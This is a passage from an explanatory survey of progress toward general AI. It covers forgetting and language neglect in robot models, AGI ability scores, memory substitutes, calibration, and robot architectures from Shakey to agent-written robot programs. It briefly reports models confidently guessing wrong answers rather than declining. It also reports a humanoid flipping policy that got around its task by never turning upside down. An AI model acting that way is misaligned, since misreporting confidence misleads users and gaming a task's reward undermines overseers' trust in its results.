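Training a network on a new task changes weights that earlier tasks depend on, so it can also make the network worse at those tasks. This loss can be much smaller in larger models. Google's PaLM-E, a 2023 model, combined language, vision and robot planning. Its smallest version, with 12 billion weights, lost 87% of its original performance at generating language, while the largest, with 562 billion, lost only about 4%.

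*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains how robot training can damage a model's grasp of language. A recording of a robot contains hundreds of images and movements but usually only one instruction. The part of the model that generates movements starts with random weights and soon learns to predict movements from the images while ignoring the instruction. The resulting corrections also change the vision-language model's weights and degrade its knowledge of language.

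Xu and colleagues tested several robot models on LIBERO-PRO's tests with moved objects and changed instructions. OpenVLA and π0, whose parts were all trained together, scored 0% on every test. π0.5 averaged 11%, and its developers had blocked the movement part's corrections from reaching the vision-language model.

APT instead trains the movement part on images alone before introducing instructions. It averaged 27% on LIBERO-PRO, which is better but still poor. In a separate test of picking up and placing unfamiliar objects, the same design succeeded in 56% of attempts without this first stage and 84% with it. Blocking the corrections was unnecessary after the first stage, so the harm seems to come largely from the order of training.

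Other experiments confirm that robot models can neglect language. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model which never received any instructions succeeded at 44.6% of simulated tasks, against 47.8% for one that did. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, gave a robot model simple instructions such as "move upward" and changed only the picture:

| Picture | Movements in the right general direction |
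|---|---|
| The one that belongs with the instruction | 98% |
| None | 63% |
| One from a movement in the opposite direction | 35% |

Random movements would score 50%, so the model often followed the misleading picture instead of the instruction. Lin and colleagues then trained a model to connect short instructions with movements without any images. A model given both this training and ordinary robot pretraining succeeded in 83% of attempts at real tasks, 45 percentage points more than a version with no robot pretraining. Most of the tasks still required vision, but the model had first learned which arm movements words such as "up" describe.

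### Do different models converge on the same representation?

Skills would carry over more easily if networks trained on different data represented the world in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues at MIT argued that networks' representations become more alike as the networks improve. They reasoned that photographs and texts both come from the same world, so networks that model either one well enough should represent that world similarly.

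It isn't possible to compare the vectors of a vision model and a language model directly, because they may have different lengths and their numbers have no common meaning. Huh and colleagues compared which items each model places close together:

1. Collect about 1,000 photographs with captions.
2. For each photograph, find the ten others whose vectors are closest in the vision model.
3. For its caption, find the ten other captions whose vectors are closest in the language model.
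4. Count how many of the ten belong to the same photographs, and divide by ten.

If the vision model places the kitchen photograph near ten others, and the language model places its caption near the captions of two of those ten, the score is 0.2. The final score is the average over all the photographs. Models with unrelated representations would score about 0.01 by chance.

Language models that were better at predicting text matched vision models more closely, although neither kind had trained on the other's data. But the highest matching score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this indicates strong agreement with a lot of noise or weak agreement with major differences.

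Later studies found problems with the measurements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that several similarity measures give larger networks higher scores even when their representations have nothing in common. Correcting for this removed most of the evidence that whole representations converge, but not the evidence that different networks have the same items as close neighbours.

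*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that even this agreement between models becomes much weaker with millions of items. Among 1,000 photographs, there may be only a dozen of cats, so two models can agree simply by grouping those together. Among millions, they would also have to agree on which cat photographs are most alike. The models seem to share broad categories but not the fine details that a robot needs.

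Some differences may be permanent, because captions rarely give exact positions and photographs can't show how slippery something is. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that robotics does not yet have a standard way to represent the state of the world.

Kareer and colleagues nevertheless found signs of convergence inside their robot model. After narrow pretraining, its vectors for human videos and robot recordings formed separate groups. As the pretraining became more varied, the groups overlapped more and the human videos became more useful. The researchers think the shared representation made the transfer possible, but their evidence is a correlation. Testing whether the overlap causes the transfer would require changing the overlap while keeping the pretraining data the same.

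## Abilities the four areas leave out

Even if skill carried over perfectly between perception, prediction, reasoning and movement, a household robot with all four could still forget within days that someone in the house is allergic to eggs. Psychologists divide the mind into faculties, such as memory and attention, and several of these have no area of AI devoted to them. Two recent lists of what a general system needs are organized by faculties.

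### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

Hendrycks and colleagues based their list on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analysis of mental tests. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The researchers divide the ten points for each broad ability on their list among narrower ones. Vision, for example, has four points for perceiving images and videos, three for generating them, two for visual reasoning and one for scanning a complex scene.

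| Ability | Closest area of AI | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | Perception | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Perception | 0 | 6 |
| Mathematics | Reasoning | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| General knowledge | None | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | None | 6 | 10 |
| Working memory | None | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | None | 0 | 0 |
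| Retrieving long-term memories | None | 4 | 4 |
| Speed | None | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The abilities match the four areas only roughly. Even if general knowledge counts as part of reasoning, where knowledge representation traditionally belongs, half of the points would still go to abilities outside the areas.

These are 2025 results, and Hendrycks and colleagues' website gives no scores for later models. Testing a later model would almost certainly produce a higher total. GPT-5 got no points for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback. The ARC-AGI-3 games require something similar. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43% on them, and models scored far higher later in 2026. Epoch AI's general index also rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, though nobody can convert scores on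 that index into scores on this test.

The total also depends on which abilities count. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces an earlier version of the theory with 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and motor skill, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same theory but gives sensory and motor skill half the total weight, so a system that scores zero on them cannot score above 50%. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues, researchers chose the tests, weights and pass mark to judge AI, although the theory was not designed for that purpose, and they should disclose those choices.

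### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

The list by Burnell and colleagues has ten faculties, eight of them basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning and resisting habits. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The list separates learning from memory, so a system that takes in a correction but loses it a week later has a failure of memory rather than of learning.

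Burnell and colleagues propose a test in three steps:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have trained on them, and an independent organisation should check them.
2. Give the same tasks, instructions and tools to a large, representative sample of adults.
3. Work out what share of these people the system outperforms in each faculty.

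This approach would compare systems with real people more directly than the ten-ability score does. But the framework came with profiles of only imaginary systems, because many of the listed abilities lack good tests. Burnell and colleagues' announcement lists the largest gaps in testing as learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, and offers $200,000 in prizes for new tests.

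### Adding up an uneven profile

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten scores, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. They warn that this can mislead, since a system could score 90% and still suffer from a kind of amnesia. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes using power means, which penalise uneven profiles:

power mean = (average of scoreᵖ)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the power mean is the ordinary mean. When p is 0.5, it is calculated by averaging the square roots of the scores and squaring the result. The square roots of GPT-5's scores, from √90 for knowledge to √0 for storing memories, add up to about 70, so their average is about 7 and the power mean is about 49. As p approaches 0, the power mean approaches the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product and is therefore zero if any score is zero.

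| Scores | Ordinary mean | Power mean, p = 0.5 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two abilities at 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One at 100%, one at 0% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 49% | 0% |

Fourati averages the power means for all values of p from −1 to 1 and calls the result a coherence-based score. GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%. To calculate these scores, Fourati uses an earlier profile, in which GPT-5 scored 58%, and replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's geometric mean is then 16%, but it would have been about 10% if that number were a hundred times smaller.

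The argument for a stricter score is that abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, so excellent spelling can't make up for a lack of working memory. Fourati adds that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, since percentages from different tests need not agree.

Strict scores are also extremely sensitive to small changes near zero. If GPT-5 had scored 1% instead of 0% for storing memories, its geometric mean would have risen from 0% to 39%. The way abilities are divided matters just as much. The older version of the theory treats storing and retrieving memories as one ability. If we average GPT-5's scores for the two, the geometric mean of the resulting nine abilities is 54%. Its geometric mean of 0% therefore reflects a decision about how to divide memory as well as a real weakness.

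A more basic objection is that machines need not have the same set of abilities as people. A person who can't form new memories is severely disabled, but a machine might do the same work another way. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition don't matter for machines. Machines also have senses that people lack, such as lidar. Whether a substitute is good enough depends on how well it works in practice.

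### Four substitutes for long-term memory

A language model's knowledge is in its weights, which normally stay fixed after release. What a user tells it goes into its context, the material it can process at once, and is lost after the conversation unless something saves it. Developers have four main ways to preserve it:

1. Long context. The software keeps the whole history in the context. This loses nothing, but the amount of calculation rises steeply with the length of the history, as it does with the size of an image.
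2. Retrieval. A program stores past conversations, searches them for passages related to the current question and adds those to the context. A question about egg-free cakes would probably bring up the allergy, but a question about breakfast might not.
3. Notes. The model writes summaries for itself, so it has to guess which details will matter later.
4. Weight updates. Further training builds the new information into the network.

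Hendrycks and colleagues call the first two "capability contortions" because each uses a strength to cover up a weakness. They say long contexts take a lot of computation and don't work for tasks that build up information over weeks.

These substitutes now do well on tests of recall. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes LongMemEval, which tests whether a system can extract facts from conversations, combine information from several conversations, keep track of time, update facts that have changed, and indicate when it has no relevant memory. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) lists scores of 96.2% for updated facts, 95.5% for questions about time, and 87.2% for combining conversations, and describes the 87.2% as the ceiling across all systems. One of the tasks on which GPT-5 scored zero was recalling a grocery list, which a product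 with retrieval can easily do. The zero is therefore out of date for such products if the memory software counts as part of the system.

However, the usual version of LongMemEval has histories of only about 115,000 tokens, which current models can read in full. The right passage is harder to find in a longer history, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that a system with perfect storage can still fail by retrieving irrelevant material. Notes can also leave out too much, which is probably one reason models did worse on ARC-AGI-3 when they could keep only their own notes.

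Memory is harder for robots because they take in so much data. In *Continual Learning*, the blogger chrhenning gives the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week. If a robot saved one image per second and each image took 196 tokens, it would fill a context of a million tokens in less than an hour and a half. A note that it watered the fern on Tuesday takes only a few tokens, but the robot has to judge that the watering is worth recording and the colour of the curtains is not. Keeping track of brackets on a production line, as Google's system did at the Mercedes-Benz plants, is much easier than remembering what happened in a household over a year.

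### Learning on the job

Remembering instructions is different from getting better at a job. A kitchen assistant can note that the oven runs hot, but learning to judge from the crust when a loaf is done takes practice, and the skill is hard to write down. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared using notes to teaching the saxophone by replacing the pupil after every attempt and giving the next one written advice, according to TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025). No pupil would learn to play this way. Patel considered AI models' lack of continual learning, or learning after release, the main obstacle to AGI.

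Models can learn within a session, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show, but the next session starts with the same weights. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, written when GPT-5.4 was current, puts the limit at about a week of experience.

Updating a model's weights is the most direct remedy, and it doesn't require retraining all of them. A layer that turns 4,000 numbers into 4,000 others has 16 million weights. A method called LoRA keeps these fixed and trains two small tables, of 4,000 × 8 and 8 × 4,000 numbers, whose product is added to the original weights. The two tables hold 64,000 numbers, 0.4% as many as the layer. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an add-on of this kind could keep adjusting as a system gains experience.

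New training takes a lot of computation, and it can also damage old skills, as it did in the smallest version of PaLM-E. The system also has to select which experiences to learn from. If it trained on every correction, it could keep repeating one user's mistake about food safety.

The air fryer experiment with π0.7 shows how far robots had progressed by April 2026. The robot retained what its human coach had taught it, but only because engineers selected the data, ran the training and tested the result. A robot that learned continually would have to do most of this itself, in a home where nobody measures its success rate.

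### Knowing when to say "I don't know"

Part of metacognition is calibration, which means having confidence that matches how often one is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration matters most when nobody is checking the answers.

AA-Omniscience, one of the tests in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, measures something related, which is how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact:

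guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 54% of the questions correctly and had a guessing rate of 88%, meaning it answered 88% of the remaining questions wrongly instead of declining. It therefore got about 40% of all the questions wrong and declined only about 6%. Artificial Analysis published the newer rates in October and November 2026.

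| Developer | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 88% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon), 11% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Anthropic | 58% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 50% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| OpenAI | | 59% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The comparison is approximate because the models ran at different effort settings and the test may have changed between the earlier and newer results. A low rate also doesn't prove good judgement, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. Still, Google's improvement is too large for these caveats to explain.

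The difference between developers suggests that guessing depends largely on what training rewards. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nothing, a model scores best by always guessing. If a wrong answer loses a point, the expected score for answering with confidence c is c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. A developer can teach a model to be more cautious by raising the penalty, but the model still needs a reasonable estimate of how likely it is to be right.

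Models also need to notice their own occasional mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four similar questions. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of single questions correctly and solved every group at least once in four attempts. But when they had to succeed consistently across a group, their average fell to 85.8%. Occasional random mistakes would cause roughly this drop, since 0.97⁴ is about 0.89. The models evidently had the ability in most cases but did not use it reliably. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with these than with mistakes in text.

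### Ordinary engineering or a missing idea?

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, argue that ordinary research and engineering can close almost all the gaps in GPT-5's profile. They distinguish this work from a "standard breakthrough", comparable to the first reasoning models, and a "paradigm shift", comparable to the pretrained transformer. Scores for spatial reasoning and navigation were already rising quickly from one model to the next. Speech and music seemed to lag mainly because the leading companies had other priorities. Claude invented facts less often than OpenAI's models, which showed that OpenAI's could improve. They thought only continual learning needed a breakthrough, probably a standard one.

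Khoja gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score at least 95% on the ten abilities by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja was more confident of this forecast in a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's essay. Khoja also helped set the target being forecast, as one of the researchers behind the ten-ability definition.

Others think something more basic is missing. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* argues that AI systems generalise much less well than people or even other mammals, and quotes the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's concern about reliability. Its example is MuZero, a DeepMind system that can play 57 Atari games but couldn't play a 58th without further training. That example is out of date, since models now learn unfamiliar games in a single session. The concern about reliability has held up better, given the results of Kelly and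 colleagues. Todd adds that even a score of 100% might not amount to AGI, because some abilities are hard to test, and that building the right software around a model is a large part of the problem.

The evidence since 2025 supports Khoja and Hiscott on guessing and on remembering facts, where conventional methods have brought large improvements. It is much less clear that these methods will produce lasting improvement in skill. Researchers could test this by giving a system the same job for three months, then comparing its work with that of a fresh copy that has read all the original's notes. If the fresh copy did just as well, notes would be an adequate substitute for continual learning in that job. If the experienced system did better, the difference would show how much it had learned but could not write down.

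## How the parts are combined into one system

A robot may see, plan and move well but still fail at a job because these abilities work badly together. For example, a household robot asked to fetch the ibuprofen from a cluttered bathroom shelf has to find the right bottle among similar ones, decide what to move out of the way, and grip the bottle without knocking over the others. Engineers can write a separate program for each step, train one network to do them all, or combine the two.

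### Shakey and the sense-plan-act pipeline

Until about 1985, most AI researchers thought that a mobile robot's software should have three stages, as Gat (1998) recounts in *On Three-Layer Architectures*:

1. Sense. A program turns sensor data into a model of the robot's surroundings.
2. Plan. A planner takes this model and a goal, and works out a list of actions.
3. Act. Another program carries out the list.

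The best-known example is Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute developed from 1966 to 1972. Shakey had a television camera, a range finder and touch sensors, but no arm, so it moved blocks by pushing them. Its world model was a set of logical statements, for example that a certain box was in a certain room. The planner STRIPS used these statements to plan a sequence of ready-made actions. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reports that the team made the surroundings easier to see by painting the blocks plain red, grey or white, choosing floor tiles without visible markings and lighting the rooms so that there were almost no shadows.

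In a pure pipeline, each stage relies on the output of the one before. If the vision program places the ibuprofen three centimetres too far left, the planner will correctly calculate a route to that wrong position. The gripper then knocks over the cough syrup, and the rest of the plan no longer matches the shelf. The shelf may also change while a slow planner is still working. Gat mentions "running researcher syndrome", in which people have to chase a robot to press its emergency stop after it has taken a wrong turn.

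Suppose the robot picks out the right bottle 90% of the time, makes a good plan 95% of the time and grips correctly 90% of the time. If these failures are independent, it succeeds in 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 77% of attempts. If it noticed every failure and could start again once, it would succeed 95% of the time.

Shakey's builders understood this and did not make it a pure pipeline. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called PLANEX that monitored each plan, detected when something had gone wrong and replanned from there. Shakey's estimate of its position also drifted as it drove, so it corrected the estimate by looking at the dark baseboards.

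Around 1990, at least three groups arrived at similar designs, partly in response to Rodney Brooks's layered robots, which did not use plans. In these designs, a fast controller links sensors directly to motors, a slow planner works out actions in advance, and a sequencer between them selects what the controller should do next. Gat advises engineers to aim for a controller that always detects its failures, since one that never fails is impossible.

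### Cognitive architectures

A cognitive architecture is a fixed arrangement of memories and processes that is supposed to support any task. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing one of the best known, Soar, in the early 1980s. The "common model of cognition" is a later attempt to state what Soar and similar architectures agree on. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) describes its main parts. Perception, movement, a memory for facts and experiences, and a memory for skills are separate modules, and they exchange information through a shared working memory. In the ibuprofen task, a cycle would go like this:

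1. Perception updates working memory, which now contains the goal, an empty hand and a tall box in front of some bottles.
2. The memory for skills contains if-then rules. One that matches the situation proposes moving an object that blocks the view.
3. The system selects one action and starts it. The action may be a movement, a change to working memory or a search for a stored fact.
4. The cycle starts again with whatever perception now reports.

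If there are two white bottles and no rule prefers either, Soar reaches what its developers call an impasse. Soar then creates a subgoal and works on it with the same cycle, as *NL2GenSym* (2025) explains. For example, it might turn both bottles to read their labels. Soar can save the solution as a new rule, which *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) likens to a program updating its own source code.

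Unlike a pipeline, a system like Soar can change its choice of action at every cycle. But people usually have to write the initial rules, the same work that held back expert systems. A separate program also has to recognise objects in camera images, such as a bottle. *NL2GenSym* uses language models to write the rules. Many language-model agents also broadly resemble Soar, with the context as working memory and saved notes as long-term memory.

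### Three present designs

In one current design, a single vision-language-action model (VLA) does the whole job. No information gets lost between stages, because training can adjust the vision part to whatever the gripper needs. But if the robot brings the wrong bottle, engineers can't easily find out why. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) contrasts this design with robots whose skills are in a program that people can inspect.

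In another design, a language model writes a program that calls specialised tools. For the ibuprofen, the program might call one tool to find the label, another to propose a grip and a third to move the arm. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) notes that such a program needs no robot training data and that people can read and correct it before the robot moves. It also criticises earlier systems of this kind because their tools moved the robot regardless of what was in the way, which would be a serious problem on a cluttered shelf.

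A third design pairs a slow planning model with a fast action model. In Google's version, Gemini Robotics ER 2 is the planner. It takes in text, images, video and sound, but its output is only text. It could tell the VLA to move the tall box to the left, watch until that is done, and then tell it to pick up the white bottle. Parada reports that the planner can now recognise when a task begins and ends, which it needs to do in order to give the next command at the right time. (The ibuprofen is only an illustration here. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare.)

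### Is one model better than two?

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to measure what it contributes. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) compared an action model on its own with the same model under two kinds of planner. The simple planner gave a new command at fixed intervals. The improved one reasoned before each command, waited for a sign that the last one had succeeded, and had notes from earlier attempts.

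| | Action model alone | With simple planner | With improved planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 70% | 70% | 78% |
| Long tasks | 25% | 41% | 67% |
| Indirect instructions | 51% | 66% | 81% |
| Fruits a real robot put on the right plate | 3 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

The percentages come from simulation, with 1,000 attempts for each kind of task. They overstate the improved planner's performance because the simulator provided data on which objects were touching. The real robot did not have this data and still performed best with the improved planner, though 15 fruits are a small sample.

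A larger planning model was not noticeably better, but the action model's ability to follow instructions was crucial. When Hu and colleagues trained π0.5 further on a single instruction, the combined system's success rate on another set of tasks fell from 73% to 32% because the planner's commands then had little effect.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports a similar advantage on eight long tasks, such as sorting rubbish by local rules. The action model alone got at most 44% of the way through a task on average, while the action model with a planner often reached nearly 80%. Several of these tasks required a web search, which probably put the lone action model at a disadvantage. With an ordinary Gemini model as the planner, 44.5% of subtasks failed, compared with 22% with the specialised planner. Better plans accounted for almost three-quarters of the difference.

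Dividing the movement itself among several networks can harm performance. *Learning-based Cooperative Robotic Paper Wrapping* (2025) compared one network for a whole wrapping job with five networks for its successive stages. The single network scored 97 for success and the five scored 90, because errors occurred in the transitions between stages. In *Track-and-Complete* (2026), a simulated humanoid walked along a log. A measure of jerkiness rose from 0.17 to 0.90 when control passed from one network to another, but only from 0.30 to 0.42 with a single network.

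But one network can be hard to train if its goals conflict. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) is about a humanoid robot that has to decide mid-flip whether to carry on. A single network trained from scratch either got around the task by not turning upside down or did not attempt a flip at all. The researchers instead used specialist networks and a program that chose between them.

These results suggest that it matters where engineers divide the system. Deciding which bottle to fetch requires broad knowledge and can take a few seconds, so a separate planner works well. Reaching for the bottle and closing the fingers around it are so closely connected that one network should probably do both.

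### Robots programmed by AI agents

In 2026 several groups had AI agents do the engineering. *GaP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a library of 51 skills for perception, grasping, planning and control. One agent divides a task into segments, others choose and connect skills for each segment, and a checking program looks for faulty connections. The agents can then test the resulting program in simulation, find what went wrong and change that part. The robot then runs the finished program without the agents.

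In a popcorn-making task, the robot's first program worked only 33% of the time in simulation. The gripper was missing the pan, so the agents replaced the grasping method, told the vision program to look for the handle, and adjusted where the robot put the pan down. The success rate rose to 94%, and a real robot succeeded 18 times out of 20.

Chen and colleagues also compared GaP with two VLAs in simulated grocery tasks:

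| | Pick an item, usual positions | Pick an item, everything moved | Share of six items packed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96% | 20% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97% | 20% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2, with GaP first moving the camera over the item | 70% | 66% | 59% |
| GaP | 95% | 97% | 98% |

The comparison favored GaP, which knew the layout of the workspace and had three-dimensional models of every object, while the VLAs had trained on examples with the items in their usual places. GaP would therefore suit a pharmacy with fixed shelves and known packages better than an unfamiliar bathroom. It is also slow. A real robot took 67 seconds on average to pick up and place an item, while industry expects about seven. In another test, robots had to plug cables into seven sockets in order. They plugged in 32 of 35 cables over five runs, but only two runs were free of mistakes.

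Agent systems also scored higher than trained models in other comparisons. On LIBERO-PRO's altered tasks, *RHO* (2026) reports a 45% success rate for programs written by agents, against 13% for π0.5. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes 42 simulated tasks on which an agent system succeeded 22% of the time and the best trained model listed succeeded 19% of the time, so neither approach is close to solving them. The two approaches can also be combined, as in *MAESTRO* (2026), where the agent can call a VLA as a tool.

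*I changed my mind about world models* (Lorica, 2026) also offers some commercial evidence. It reports that agents at the warehouse-robot company Ambi Robotics analysed 500 events and proposed three improvements in about ten hours. When the company tried them in customers' warehouses, two made the robots slower and one added 4.2 packages an hour. Although most of the ideas failed, the agents produced them easily enough to make testing them practical.

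It is unclear how much structure people still need to provide. When Chen and colleagues had a language model write ordinary code instead of connecting ready-made skills, every attempt failed, though the model was small and cheap. *OpenRUA* (2026) gave coding agents only a terminal, basic tools and the documentation for the robot's standard software. In 97% of attempts the agents wrote their own programs to process the sensor data, and in half they wrote programs that corrected movements in progress.

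### A collection of services or one general learner?

If narrow programs can cooperate this well, general intelligence may not require a general system. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, made this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). AI can automate the tasks of AI development one by one, such as collecting data, designing networks and testing them. Once it has, a development service can build a new service for any task people want done. If no existing service can open a childproof cap, for example, the development service can build one that does. Together, the services could do everything a general agent could, although each would have a limited job.

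Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave an economic version of this argument in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). The most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses have a reason to use cheaper specialised agents. General intelligence might therefore appear in a network of agents that pass work to each other before any single agent has it.

One objection is that some important knowledge may not belong to any of the services. For example, ibuprofen can cause dangerous bleeding in someone who takes blood thinners, but unless somebody anticipated this, neither the service that reads labels nor the one that moves the arm would check for it. A coordinator with broad knowledge could catch the problem, but one that could do this for any task would already have much of what people mean by general intelligence. Drexler's supporters can reply that the coordinator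 still needn't be able to do the work itself or have long-term goals of its own. If AGI is defined by what a whole system can do, the collection of services would count either way.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a different conclusion from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers built in their own understanding of the problem. This helped at first, but search and learning, general methods that could use more computation, did better in the end. On this view, a hand-designed division into vision, planning and grasping will eventually hold a robot back. Hu and colleagues concede that a perfect action model would make a separate planner almost pointless, but they expect more realistic future models to be reliable only at short commands.

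Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people had not stopped building in knowledge. Convolutional networks, for example, succeeded partly because their designers made them respond to an object in the same way wherever it appears in a picture. That example is weaker now, because vision transformers have much less of this built-in structure and do very well with enough data. For robotics, a better reply is that Sutton's examples come from areas where computation or data became plentiful, while robot recordings are still scarce. A planner that has learned from the internet can make up for some of the shortage.

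Drexler and Sutton also partly answer different questions, because general learning can produce the services Drexler describes. Google DeepMind (2025) made the planner and the action model of Gemini Robotics 1.5 by training Gemini models further on different data. Sutton's argument counts against divisions that people design, but much less against those a learned system makes itself. In GaP, people supplied the 51 skills and agents decided how to connect them. In *OpenRUA*, agents also wrote many of the parts.

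## Whether general intelligence needs senses and a body

Google's robot planner takes in images and sound but puts out only text, so another model has to do the moving. Some researchers think that a system without a body could never be generally intelligent, however well it plans. This is the embodiment thesis, after the word for having a body with sensors and actuators. It covers four different claims:

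- Learning: a system can become intelligent only by sensing and acting in the world.
- Understanding: a system without senses doesn't know what its words mean.
- Generality: a system that can't do physical tasks doesn't count as general.
- Usefulness: a system without a body can't do much of the work people need.

A model trained only on text might be able to design a good bridge. This would show that it had learned something useful, but not whether it understands the word "bridge" or has general intelligence.

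### Brooks's robots

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, then at MIT, made the best-known case for starting with bodies in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). Shakey built a model of its surroundings and then planned. Brooks's robots instead had layers that connected sensors to motors fairly directly. A robot called Allen had three:

1. Avoid. If the sonar detects something close, move away from it.
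2. Wander. Every ten seconds or so, choose a new direction at random.
3. Explore. Look for a distant place and head towards it.

All the layers ran at once, and a higher one could override the signals of a lower one. If the exploring layer broke down, the robot could still wander without hitting anything. No layer had a central model of the room. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, since a robot can look again instead of consulting a stored description. Another robot, Herbert, collected drink cans from offices. Its hand closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers, so it would also take a can that someone held out to it.

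Brooks supported this approach with an argument from evolution:

1. Evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to fish and insects, while humans and their language, writing and science are very recent.
2. The time an ability took to evolve is a rough guide to how difficult it is.
3. Reasoning must therefore be fairly simple once a creature can sense and act.
4. So researchers should build simple but complete creatures first, and add reasoning later.

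The time an ability took to evolve may be a poor guide to its difficulty, because evolution was not directed toward producing reasoning. Reasoning may have come late because few animals needed it. Even if reasoning is easy for a creature that can already sense and act, it could be possible without those abilities. Language models learned to prove theorems without ever having moved. Brooks's supporters can correctly reply that people with bodies wrote the text these models learned from, but they then concede that a machine can skip the physical stage if others have been through it.

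The layered approach produced very successful simple robots. In his 2018 essay *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, Brooks credits it with more than 20 million robots in people's homes. But adding layers never led from insect-like behaviour to human-like reasoning, and Brooks guessed in the same essay that human-level AI would take hundreds of years.

### Is language too thin a record of the world?

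LeCun gives a different reason for thinking that machines have to learn from more than text. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, an interview by an investor in LeCun's company, reports the calculation behind it:

1. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye sends data to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, at roughly one byte per second per fibre. That makes 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000, or about 10¹⁴ bytes.
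2. The text used to train a large language model is about the same size, and would take a person some 400,000 years to read.
3. A small child therefore gets as much data from sight alone as the largest models get from text.
4. So training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that text leaves out something essential. Browning and LeCun defended this premise in *AI and the limits of language* in 2022. They argued that language is good at describing separate objects and their relations, but bad at describing irregular shapes, the way things move, or the adjustments a surfer makes on a wave. They concluded that a system trained only on language would always fall far short of human intelligence, even if it trained "until the heat death of the universe".

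Counting bytes is a poor way to measure what a child learns. A child who stares at the ceiling for an hour receives about seven billion bytes of visual data and learns almost nothing from them. LeCun's own predictive architectures are designed to discard most visual detail. Children born blind learn to talk and reason without any visual data, which shows that it isn't necessary for either. They still have touch and hearing, so their example doesn't prove that text would be enough.

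Some of the essay's evidence is also out of date. Browning and LeCun wrote that language models could remember only roughly a paragraph, and could explain long division but not do it. Four years later, a Claude model refuted the 3SUM hypothesis in a run of 16 million tokens. LeCun now makes an exception for mathematics and coding, where he says reasoning consists largely of manipulating symbols. That distinction is reasonable, but models have also done well in other fields. In OpenAI's GDPval, for example, experts usually rated GPT-5.2's work at least as good as professionals'. LeCun also told Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. GPT-6 Astra predicted them when it modelled the guards' patrols in a maze game, though a grid of coloured cells is much easier to predict than a kitchen.

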